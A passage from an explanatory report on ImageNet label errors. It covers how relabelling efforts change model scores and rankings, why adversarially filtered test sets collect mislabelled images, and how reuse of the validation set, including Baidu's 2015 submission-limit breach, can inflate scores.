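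Many of the images without a ReaL label contain an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* includes a check of 50 of them by a doctoral student, who found such an object in 64%, found none in 16%, and could not decide on the other 20%. The sample is small, and an image can contain an ImageNet object and still have the wrong label. But the check suggests that a missing ReaL label usually results from the raters' caution, and that 15.7% is too high.

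ReaL probably misses some errors too. Beyer and colleagues accepted about 25,000 labels because models agreed with them, and models trained on ImageNet's labels can learn its mistakes. For animals, the team also counted the original label as a sixth vote, reasoning that the original workers could consult expert websites. The results for the weasel family suggest that this gave the original labels too much weight.

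### How far to trust the 12%

Volkov and colleagues are not experts on animals, and neither are their annotators, who used the nature-identification site iNaturalist for difficult species. The annotators come from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and had to learn about some classes, such as the abaya (a loose robe worn by some Muslim women), from the web. Their shared table of definitions keeps them consistent with one another, but a wrong definition affects every image of that class. People still differ over which objects stand out. The suggestions from models may also have influenced the annotators, even though the team hid which model each one came from, and this could bias the labels towards the answers models already tend to give.

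ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so the 12% does not directly describe the 1.28 million training labels. Its definitions also come from the validation images, so they may not fit the training images where the two sets differ, as with the canoes.

The 12% also depends on the team's preference for keeping images where possible and renaming a class when its pictures did not match its name. If "canoe" keeps its dictionary meaning, all 50 of its validation labels are wrong, but if the class is renamed "kayak", all 50 are right. Holding every class to its WordNet definition would give a higher error rate for the same photographs.

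## What happens to scores and rankings when the labels are corrected?

Most models score higher on corrected labels. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gain little compared with the others, so the gap between the two groups narrows and sometimes reverses. The corrected scores all use a form of multi-label accuracy, which counts a model's first guess as right if it matches any label that people judged correct.

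### Two early warnings

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues scored about 30 models, from AlexNet to the best of that year, on both the original labels and their new ReaL labels. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Of the two best single models, Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on ReaL.

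These slopes exaggerate the slowdown, because ReaL scores start higher and have less room to rise. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, the error rate fell by 51% on the original labels (from 23.9% to 11.6%) and by 45% on ReaL (from 17.1% to 9.5%), so most of the progress was real. However, a lead of less than a point between two top models could disappear on ReaL.

Beyer and colleagues also evaluated the original labels as if they were a model's guesses. The labels scored 90.02% on ReaL, while Noisy Student got 90.55% and BiT-L 90.54%. The best networks therefore agreed with the new raters slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did.

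In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues checked a top model's mistakes by hand. The model, which had three billion parameters, scored 89.5% on the original labels. Its multi-label accuracy was 96.3% on the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled in 2020, allowing more than one label per image. That left 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers looked at them and discussed the ones they disagreed on. In one image, the model had labelled a yellow car with no taxi sign "taxi". The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and decided that the model was right.

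"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" reports that in about 44% of a model's apparent mistakes, the model was right, the label was wrong, or the picture was too unclear to judge. Accounting for these cases raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

The reviewers looked only at images on which the model disagreed with the existing labels. If the model had matched a wrong label, nobody checked the image, so this kind of review can raise a score but never lower it. Guo measured how much that matters on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier zero-shot model could not classify. Half of them come from ImageNet, and Guo could use ReImageNet's labels on nearly all of those. When Guo accepted the new labels as well as the old ones, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to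 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the new labels, on the images that had any, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under the stricter rule, the model gained credit for a quarter of its old errors but lost credit for the 13% of its old successes in which it had named things that were not in the picture.

### Scores in 2026

Volkov and colleagues removed wrong labels as well as adding missing ones, so a model's score on ReImageNet can go down. They tested ten models on the 48,114 validation images that contain something from the 1,000 classes. They also treated synonymous classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", as one.

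| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| SigLIP2-g | zero-shot | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | nearest training images | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| SigLIP2 | zero-shot | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 |
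| SigLIP | zero-shot | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |

DINOv3 learned from images without labels, but here it classifies a photograph by finding the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and using their labels. Its gain is close to that of the supervised models.

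The same group had found this pattern a few months earlier in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which used an earlier version of the labels for 625 classes. It left out most wild animals because the annotators could not reliably tell them apart. With these labels, PaliGemma 2, a small multimodal model, gained 10.8 points and GPT-4o gained 6.0, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. This narrowed GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7.

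Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that contained nothing from the 1,000 classes. This rule helps weak models most, so it exaggerates PaliGemma 2's gain. The rule matters much less for GPT-4o, whose gap to EVA-02 on the corrected labels is 8.0 points when those images are excluded.

A multimodal model's score also depends on how researchers turn its text into one of the 1,000 classes. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% on the original labels when Kisel and colleagues gave it the full list of classes and counted any answer not on the list as wrong. It scored 62.0% when they let it name the object freely and used software to pick the closest class name. That difference is more than twice the 8.6 points it gained from better labels. GPT-4o did better with the list (76.4%, with off-list answers matched to the closest class) than with free naming (70.9%). Volkov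 and colleagues used free naming for GPT-5.4, so its 72.54% may be lower than it could achieve.

The models score much higher on multiple-choice tests. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o picked the original label 99.6% of the time when the other three options were random classes, 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes.

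### Matching labels that are wrong

Correcting the labels changed EVA-02's accuracy by only 0.05 points, but well over a thousand of its predictions went from being marked right to wrong, and well over a thousand went the other way. The following calculation uses only figures published by Volkov and colleagues, though they do not make it themselves.

EVA-02 repeats the original label on at least about a third of the 4,150 images whose original label the annotators rejected. It matches the original label on 91.33% of all 48,114 images, or about 43,940. The annotators accepted the original label on 43,964 images, either as the only correct label or as one of several. EVA-02 names a correct class on 96.91% of the 28,685 images with one label and on 96.68% of the 15,279 with several, or about 42,570 in total. Every match on these images is also a correct answer, so at most about 42,570 of the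 matches can be on them. The other 1,370 or so must be on images whose original label was rejected.

A model can't match a wrong label by recognising the object, because the object the label names is not in the picture. One photograph that Volkov and colleagues relabelled shows a snake that ImageNet calls a Saharan horned viper. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected the label to sidewinder, an American rattlesnake that looks very similar. If the training images contain the same mix-up, a network trained on them will learn to call some sidewinders horned vipers, and those answers will count as correct on validation images with the same error.

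On the same 4,150 images, EVA-02 gave a corrected label about 1,400 times. It therefore gained about as many correct answers as it lost, so its total hardly changed.

The calculation gives no such minimum for GPT-5.4. The model matches the original label on about 34,900 images and answers correctly on about 35,530 of the images whose original label is right, so all of its matches could be on those images. Because the second number is larger, on at least 620 of those images GPT-5.4 must have correctly named an object other than the one in the original label.

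Beyer and colleagues had already found signs that networks learn how ImageNet was labelled. On the "desktop computer" images, Noisy Student matched the original label 71% of the time, while a random choice among the correct labels would match it only 30% of the time. The network had apparently learned which kinds of desk pictures get the label "desktop computer".

They also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing the cause. They trained one ResNet-50 on the original labels for 90 passes through the training data, and another for 900. The two scored almost the same on the original validation labels, 76.0% and 75.9%, but on ReaL the one trained for longer scored 81.6%, against 82.5% for the other. With a larger network, ResNet-152, the drop on ReaL was twice as big. They then removed the training images whose labels didn't match BiT-L's predictions, about 10% of the total. With those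 images gone, the ResNet-50 trained for longer scored slightly higher on ReaL than the other, at 83.3% against 82.8%. Long training on uncorrected labels seems to teach a network patterns that help it match only those labels.

### Are the corrections themselves wrong?

A simpler explanation for EVA-02's 1,370 matches is that some of the corrections may be mistaken, and EVA-02 may have recognised an object that the annotators missed or misnamed. This is a serious concern for these images, because the annotators changed many of their answers in the second look described earlier. They went back over all 2,972 images in the 625 classes whose original label they had rejected, this time with anonymous suggestions that included the original label and GPT-4o's prediction. Their changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these images from 34% to 55%.

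One can estimate how much this explains from Kisel and colleagues' figures for how often each model was right under both sets of labels. These figures imply that on the 2,972 images, EVA-02 gave a label the annotators had rejected 61% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-4o is not a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, although OpenAI has not published its training data and it may have seen some of them.

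GPT-4o gives the original label on 86% of the images where the annotators accepted it as the only label, and on 38% of the images where they rejected it. If GPT-4o is equally reliable on both sets, and all its matches with rejected labels come from mistaken corrections, about 44% of the corrections would have to be mistaken. EVA-02, which is right on about 96% of the accepted images, would then match about 43% of the rejected labels. It actually matches 61%, so about 18 points remain unexplained.

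This is a rough estimate. The disputed images are probably harder than the others, and if GPT-4o does worse on them than EVA-02 does, the remainder shrinks. But some of GPT-4o's matches may come from confusing similar objects, which would make the share of mistaken corrections smaller and the remainder larger. Mistaken corrections probably account for a good part of EVA-02's matches, but are unlikely to account for all of them. Look-alike wild animals can't be the main reason either, because most of them were not among the 625 classes.

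### What happens to the ranking

Correcting the labels changes models' scores more than their ranking. Guo compared the rankings on ImageNet-Hard before and after correction using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. Identical rankings give a τ of 1. Guo found a τ of 0.90 on a sample of the whole benchmark and 0.93 on the half from ImageNet under the stricter scoring, where models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

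In the table from Volkov and colleagues, 4 of the 45 model pairs swap order, which gives a τ of 0.82. EVA-02 stays first and the three multimodal models stay last. In all four swaps, a zero-shot model overtakes one that uses ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP2-g and SigLIP2 pass EfficientNetV2, and SigLIP2 and SigLIP pass DINOv3, each by less than 0.8 points. The annotators could see suggestions from OpenCLIP, a zero-shot model of the same general kind as SigLIP, and this may have biased a few labels towards the zero-shot models.

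Multi-label accuracy is lenient because a model only has to identify the easiest labelled object in an image. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cut the images into 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. On the crops, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, while SigLIP2-g's fell from 89.0% to 78.9%, which put it first. The change may be partly due to the supervised models having trained on whole images, so it can't be attributed to labels alone.

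Northcutt and colleagues reported the largest changes in 2021, when they compared 34 networks. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking over the whole validation set. But on the images where most workers had rejected the original label and agreed on another, it moved the small ResNet-18 from last place to first and the large NASNet from first to 29th.

After Northcutt and colleagues set aside images without a clear answer, only 2.9% of the test images were mislabelled, too few to change the overall ranking of models. To simulate a messier dataset, they randomly removed correctly labelled images, which increased the share of mislabelled ones. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning systematic mistakes, and that researchers may have chosen the designs of newer networks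 partly because they scored well on the faulty labels.

The way they selected the images weakens this result. Their algorithm used a ResNet-50 to find possible errors, and the corrected label was the alternative the algorithm proposed. The subset therefore favours networks whose predictions resemble that ResNet-50's, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did best on it. Still, Kisel and colleagues found a similar reversal with labels made in a different way. On images whose single correct label differs from the original, EVA-02 ranked 12th of 13 models, although it ranked first overall. InternVL3.5, a multimodal model that ranked 11th overall, came first on these images.

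### When noisy labels still rank models correctly

Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Don't Label Twice* that label errors usually do little harm to rankings. They compare two ways of using a fixed number of labels to find the better of two models. One is to collect several labels per image and take the majority, as ImageNet's builders did. The other is to collect one label per image for several times as many images. They prove that the second is better when the total number of labels is large, if the task has two classes and each label is more likely right than wrong.

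If each label is correct with probability q, and label errors are independent of the models' errors, a model with a true lead of ε has an expected lead of (2q − 1)ε on the noisy labels. With q = 0.8, a true lead of one point becomes 0.6 points. The lead stays positive as long as q is above 0.5, so the better model can still be identified with enough images.

Taking the majority of three votes raises label accuracy from 80% to 89.6% and the expected lead from 0.6 points to 0.79, a factor of 1.32. For three votes this factor is always 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of a single vote, and it is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many images reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra images help more than the extra votes. The full proof needs a more exact method than this comparison. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations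 of values by computer and found no exception.

They do not extend the proof to more than two classes, and call that a challenging open problem. Random errors should do even less damage among 1,000 classes. A wrong label always counts the wrong model as correct when there are only two classes, but a label chosen at random from 1,000 would almost never match either model's guess, so the danger comes from errors that a model can predict.

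Dorner and Hardt's proof excludes that danger by assumption. They assume that, among the images only one model gets right, the labels are at least as accurate where the better model is right as where the worse one is. Suppose the better model alone is right on 600 images and the worse one alone on 500. If 90% of the labels are correct in both groups, the better model is marked right on 540 of its own images and 50 of the other's, and the worse one on 450 and 60, so the better one leads by 80. If the labels are 85% correct in the first group and 95% in the second, the better model is marked right on 510 and 25, and the worse one on 475 and 90, so the worse one leads by 30. Testing on more images would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a model that has trained on part of the test set, and say that several labels per image can help in such cases.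 That works only if most workers get the label right, which they did not with the ferrets.

Northcutt and colleagues and Dorner and Hardt therefore disagree about whether label errors favour some models. No theorem can settle this, because the answer depends on the dataset. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems takes the broader view that noisy labels are not a problem for reliable benchmarking, and points to rankings that stayed the same on a much noisier dataset. On ImageNet, the assumption that errors favour no model looks reasonable when both models learned from the same labels in much the same way, since they pick up similar habits, but doubtful when only one of them learned from those labels. SigLIP2-g leads EfficientNetV2 by 0.76 points on the corrected labels. Errors unrelated to the models would only have shrunk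 that lead on the original labels, but there EfficientNetV2 leads by 0.33 points.

The results from Volkov and colleagues suggest how large a lead must be before label errors can be ignored. Correcting the labels changed the gap between any two of the four models that use ImageNet's training labels by at most 1.2 points. It changed the gap between one of these models and a zero-shot model by up to 2.9 points, and between one of them and a multimodal model by up to 6.0. The gap between two networks with similar designs and training would probably change by less than 1.2 points. But many recent papers report leads of around half a point, which is smaller than the largest shift even among models trained on the same labels.

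## Do harder test sets built from ImageNet measure recognition better?

A harder test might better separate the best models when they score within half a point of each other. Builders usually make one by keeping the images that existing models get wrong. This method collects label errors along with difficult pictures, because even a perfect model is marked wrong on a mislabeled image. Guo measured the effect on the validation set in November 2026. Among the images that 66 supervised models all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

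### Keeping the images that models fail

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) argued in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that ImageNet scores overstate how well models recognize objects. Its test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from the surroundings. For example, cows usually stand on green pasture, so a network may answer "cow" because of the grass. The team reasoned that removing every image a standard network gets right would also remove those it gets right for such reasons.

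Their test set, ImageNet-A, uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They left out look-alike and overlapping classes so that any confusion would be a serious mistake, since mistaking one terrier for another is a much smaller error than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded new photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and had two versions of ResNet-50 classify ten crops of each, choosing only among the 200 classes. They deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, and graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear pictures showing only one class.

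For the dragonfly class, the team started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only the ones the networks got wrong left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images across 200 classes. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual ImageNet images of these classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% on ImageNet-A. The team estimated the students' accuracy at about 90%.

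Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, suspected that many failures occur because the object is too small or off to one side. They resized each image to 36 scales, cropped it at nine positions per scale, and counted a model as successful if it classified any of the 324 crops correctly. Even AlexNet reached 90% on the validation set this way. The measure is generous, since 324 different random guesses would include the right one of 1,000 classes 32% of the time.

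They then kept only the images that CLIP, a zero-shot model from OpenAI, got wrong in all 324 versions. The images came from ImageNet's validation set, from copies of it with added noise, fog and similar damage, and from five other test sets, including ImageNet-A. After removing 295 images that were impossible to classify, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark", they had 13,630. The first author flagged 3,133 of these as doubtful, and the team removed 2,280 of them after groups of students had reviewed them. They also dropped 370 images from pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub". This left 10,980 images in ImageNet-Hard, and the team estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong. EfficientNet-L2 scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 39.0% on ImageNet-Hard.

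### Hard for which model?

ImageNet-A was hardest for networks similar to the one used to filter its images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each percentage point gained on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets built without such filtering, earlier models' scores dropped less, but later models closed the gap with their ImageNet accuracy much more slowly.

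By 2026 the best of Guo's models scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 ImageNet-A images, about as well as the students. Researchers still use the set to measure robustness. *TuringViT* (2026) averages accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet-A, for its main robustness score. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-A's images as naturally hard examples, with unusual objects, viewpoints and backgrounds.

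Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes only from how its images are framed. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the images and cropped them to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. With the same change, ViT-B/32, another supervised network, reached 24.69%, slightly above a network designed for robustness. A model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to focus on the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

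ImageNet-Hard is similarly biased against CLIP, the model used to filter its images. CLIP scores 1.86% on it, below AlexNet's 7.34%, and all 68 models from the related OpenCLIP family score below 16%. These results don't show whether CLIP is worse than AlexNet at recognising hard images in general.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically on language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the other models changed with the filter. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filter did especially badly. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, an early sign that the labels might be causing some of the difficulty.

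### How a filter concentrates wrong labels

Guo could measure this directly because people had relabelled the whole validation set. The study used 103 public classifiers as filters: 67 supervised models, 22 zero-shot models, and 14 models pretrained on very large outside datasets and then adapted to ImageNet. One supervised model finished running too late, so the main calculation used the other 66. The study used ReImageNet to judge whether each label was correct.

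All 66 models got the same 1,892 images wrong. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a firm decision on 1,833 of them, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed objects from several classes. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single class, which every model failed to name. A harder test is supposed to collect images of this last kind.

Guo calls the images that pass a filter survivors, and relates the share of wrong labels among them to three other quantities:

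θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of images in the original set with a wrong label, c is the share of those images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. The result, θ, is the share of survivors with a wrong label.

Suppose a set has 10,000 images and 1,000 of them have wrong labels, so π is 10%. If 500 of the mislabelled images survive, c is 50%. If 500 of the 9,000 correctly labelled images also survive, there are 1,000 survivors and f is 10%. Then θ = 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.10, or 50%. If a stricter filter leaves 300 mislabelled images and 100 correctly labelled ones, c is 30%, f is 4%, and θ is 75%. The stricter filter removes 200 more mislabelled images, but θ rises because the filter removes a larger proportion of the correctly labelled ones.

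Guo's actual counts imply that about 21% of the mislabelled images remained after filtering with all 66 models, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The other 79% were removed because at least one model gave the same wrong label. All 66 models had trained on ImageNet's labels, so they could have learned some of the same mistakes.

A mild filter has a smaller effect. Keeping only the images that a single ResNet-50 failed left about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Across 462 filters built from the 66 models, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halved. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern, and it predicted the results for filters built from the other two groups of models to within 2.4 points on average. The curve was less accurate for the strictest filter on ImageNetV2, a newly collected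 test set, where it predicted wrong labels on 46% of the images that all 66 models failed, but people had judged 67% of those labels wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues had used much the same method to find label errors, flagging images whose labels a model gave low probability. Guo ranked images by the probability the 66 models gave to their labels and kept those with the lowest, as many as the strictest filter had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels. A strict filter therefore finds label errors about as well as an error detector does, but people who use an error detector expect to fix or discard the images it finds.

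### Why ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A differ

Half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so Guo could match 5,646 of its images to their originals and look up the new labels. Of the 5,464 images with a firm decision, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. That is more than double the builders' estimate, but they estimated the rate for the whole benchmark and did not describe how they checked.

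For the other half, Guo relied on one volunteer, who judged 200 images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and called 41% of those mislabelled. The share was 34% for sketches and 66% for photographs from ObjectNet, a test of objects in unusual positions. ObjectNet's labels come from how its photographs were taken, so some of the 66% may be correctly labelled objects that nobody could recognise from the picture.

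The same volunteer judged 200 ImageNet-A images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that could be decided, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. The rate in the validation set is 11.1%, or 6.5% for the same 200 classes, so there was no measurable excess in ImageNet-A. An excess is still possible, because the rate would be 37% if all 60 undecided images were mislabelled, and the volunteer missed 29% of the wrong labels in a small set with known answers. Guo also had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check the labels, but together they caught only one of the 14 errors the volunteer had found in ImageNet-A.

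The restricted list of answers explains part of the difference. Guo ran a version of ImageNet-A's filter, with one ResNet-50 instead of two, on the validation images of the 200 classes. When the network could choose any of the 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images passed the filter, and 28% of those had wrong labels. When it could choose only among the 200, 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had wrong labels, far below the 60% expected from the curve when so few images pass.

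A network can't confuse two breeds of terrier if only one is on the list. Similarly, if a photograph of a sidewinder is labelled "horned viper" and "sidewinder" is not on the list, the network may predict "horned viper" and match the wrong label. The shorter list therefore removes correctly and wrongly labelled images in similar proportions, so c and f in the formula both fall by about two-thirds and θ hardly changes.

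But 24% is still well above the 6.5% for these classes, so something else must have lowered the rate in the published set. The most likely reason is human review. The students chose each ImageNet-A image as a clear example of its class and discarded most candidates. For ImageNet-Hard, an image stayed in unless somebody objected to it, and most images were inspected only by the first author. The photographs also came from different sources, and iNaturalist's labels may have been more reliable from the start.

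### Estimates for other test sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six derived test sets without relabelling them. They used GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, whose mistakes have little in common, and considered only images on which both models gave the same answer. On validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time according to ReImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-A, the shared answer differed from the label on 14.80% of the 3,541 images where the models agreed. If the models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets, the remaining 12.23%, about 433 images, would be label errors.

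| Test set | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer contradicts the set's label | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
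| CounterAnimal (animals in unusual settings) | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues describe these numbers as lower bounds because they leave out every image on which the two models disagree, including more than half of ImageNet-A. The numbers are lower bounds only if the models behave on the derived sets as they do on ImageNet. That is doubtful for sketches and for images selected because a network failed on them. Two good models could easily make the same mistake more often on such images, and some of the supposed label errors would then be model errors.

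They also conclude that the derived sets amplify ImageNet's labelling errors, because the rates in the third column are 1.7 to 5.8 times those in the second. The estimates don't establish this, because the largest estimate is 5.8% of a set, while about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong.

### What is left after checking the labels

Scoring the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard with only the new labels changes the best model's accuracy by just one point, but corrected labels have a larger effect on comparisons between kinds of model. Taori and colleagues proposed measuring effective robustness, a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. Guo found that the effective robustness of the 22 zero-shot models on ImageNet-Hard averaged −3.7 points with the original answers and +2.1 with corrected ones, so the models went from worse than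 expected to better. This reversal is uncertain because Claude and GPT made the corrections outside the ImageNet half, choosing partly from a zero-shot model's suggestions. On the ImageNet half, which people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

Checking the labels of hard images before using them gives a cleaner test. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised models got wrong, and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both ReImageNet and ReaL. The 36 models not used in the filtering averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444, and 79% on the full validation set. Wrong labels accounted for 48% of their errors on the 5,735 images. But the models still got more than half of the 444 wrong, so some photographs are hard even though their labels are correct.

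Some models moved by as many as eight places between the unchecked and checked sets. Part of that movement is chance, since the standard error of a score near 44% on 444 images is about 2.4 points. A stricter filter makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer images. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 models got wrong, only 41 passed the same check.

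## Has repeated use of the public validation set inflated scores?

Repeated use of the validation set has probably inflated ImageNet scores, most likely by less than a percentage point. In theory the inflation could be many times larger. Nobody has measured it exactly, because that would take new photographs collected in precisely the same way as the originals.

### Choosing a model on the images that judge it

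Teams get a score on the official test set by uploading their predictions to the organisers' server, and the rules allow only two submissions a week. Anyone can score any number of models on the public validation set. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, note that most ImageNet papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set.

Much of this selection happens automatically. Training a network takes many passes through the training images, and its accuracy on other images rises and falls between passes. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used software library, scores the network on the validation set after every pass and keeps the best-scoring copy (a "checkpoint"). The published code for three well-known networks, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, prints the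 validation score under the name "test". Researchers also use the validation images to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how fast the network learns.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a researcher has ten equally good checkpoints, so their validation scores differ only by luck. If any two of them differ on 2,000 of the 50,000 images, with one right and the other wrong, each score will typically be about 32 images above or below the average. The best of the ten, which is the one reported in the paper, will beat the average by about 49 images, or 0.1 points. With 100 equally good checkpoints, the gain is about 0.16 points. ViT-5's lead of about 300 images is far larger than that, but MoE-ViE's lead of 25 images is smaller than what a team could gain by trying a few more versions than its rival.

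### The Baidu case

In May 2015 the organisers announced that one group had used several accounts to get around the submission limit (ImageNet, 2015). In a fuller notice two weeks later, they named the Chinese search company Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, its team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the rule allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them within five days in March.

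The leading companies were competing over tenths of a point. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* gave top-5 error rates between 4.8% and 4.94% for Google and Microsoft, which Baidu had just beaten. The organisers explained that a team with many submissions gains a small but potentially significant advantage by picking the best of a set of very similar models. If all 200 of Baidu's submissions had been equally good and had made their mistakes independently, the best would have beaten the average by about 0.19 points, more than the gap between Google and Microsoft. The real submissions were presumably much alike, which would make the gain smaller. The organisers also objected that the team could use the test scores to decide what to try next, an effect that is much harder to calculate.

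The challenge organisers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with others', and asked it to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months. Ren Wu, who signed the team's reply, apologised for a "mistake". After an inquiry, Baidu dismissed a team leader who, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, had directed junior engineers to exceed the submission limit. AIwire (2015) identified the dismissed scientist as Wu, who told the site that the team had broken no rules and that the cheating allegation was baseless.

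A team that scores 200 models on the public validation set breaks no rule, and nobody outside the team can count them.

### How bad it could get

The effect of reuse depends on whether researchers choose their models before or after seeing any scores. Suppose they fix k models in advance and then score all of them on n images. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on how to run a trustworthy leaderboard, give the standard bound for this case. The probability that one model's score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

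ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n))

For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, this is √(10.6/100,000), or about 1.03 percentage points, so with 95% confidence all 1,000 scores are within about a point of the models' true accuracies. Because k, the number of models, is inside a logarithm, a million models would raise the bound only to 1.3 points.

The bound no longer applies if a researcher looks at one model's score before designing the next, as practically everyone does. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count how many models the bound would then have to cover. Each score can take any of n + 1 values, from no images right to all of them, and each value might lead the researcher to try something different. After k rounds, the researcher might have reached any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, so the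 possible error grows roughly like √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, that is √0.02, or about 14 points. This estimate leaves out constants, so it shows only the rough scale of the possible error.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces this kind of inflation without looking at the images. In the simplest case, with two possible labels, the attacker submits lists of random guesses, discards every list that gets less than half the labels right, and combines the remaining lists by majority vote for each image.

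Suppose we make 1,000 lists of random guesses at 4,000 binary labels. A list gets 2,000 right on average, give or take about 32. About 500 lists get at least half right, and these average about 2,025 correct, or 50.6%, by luck. Each of them is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given label. A majority vote of these lists combines their small advantages and gets about 61% of the 4,000 labels right. On any other labels it would still get about 50%, because the guesses are unrelated to the task.

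With 50,000 labels, chance changes each list's accuracy less, and the same 1,000 submissions would give an accuracy of about 53%. The simple attack's gain of about 3 points is smaller than the 14 points given by √(k/n), but both grow in proportion to √k.

### The Ladder

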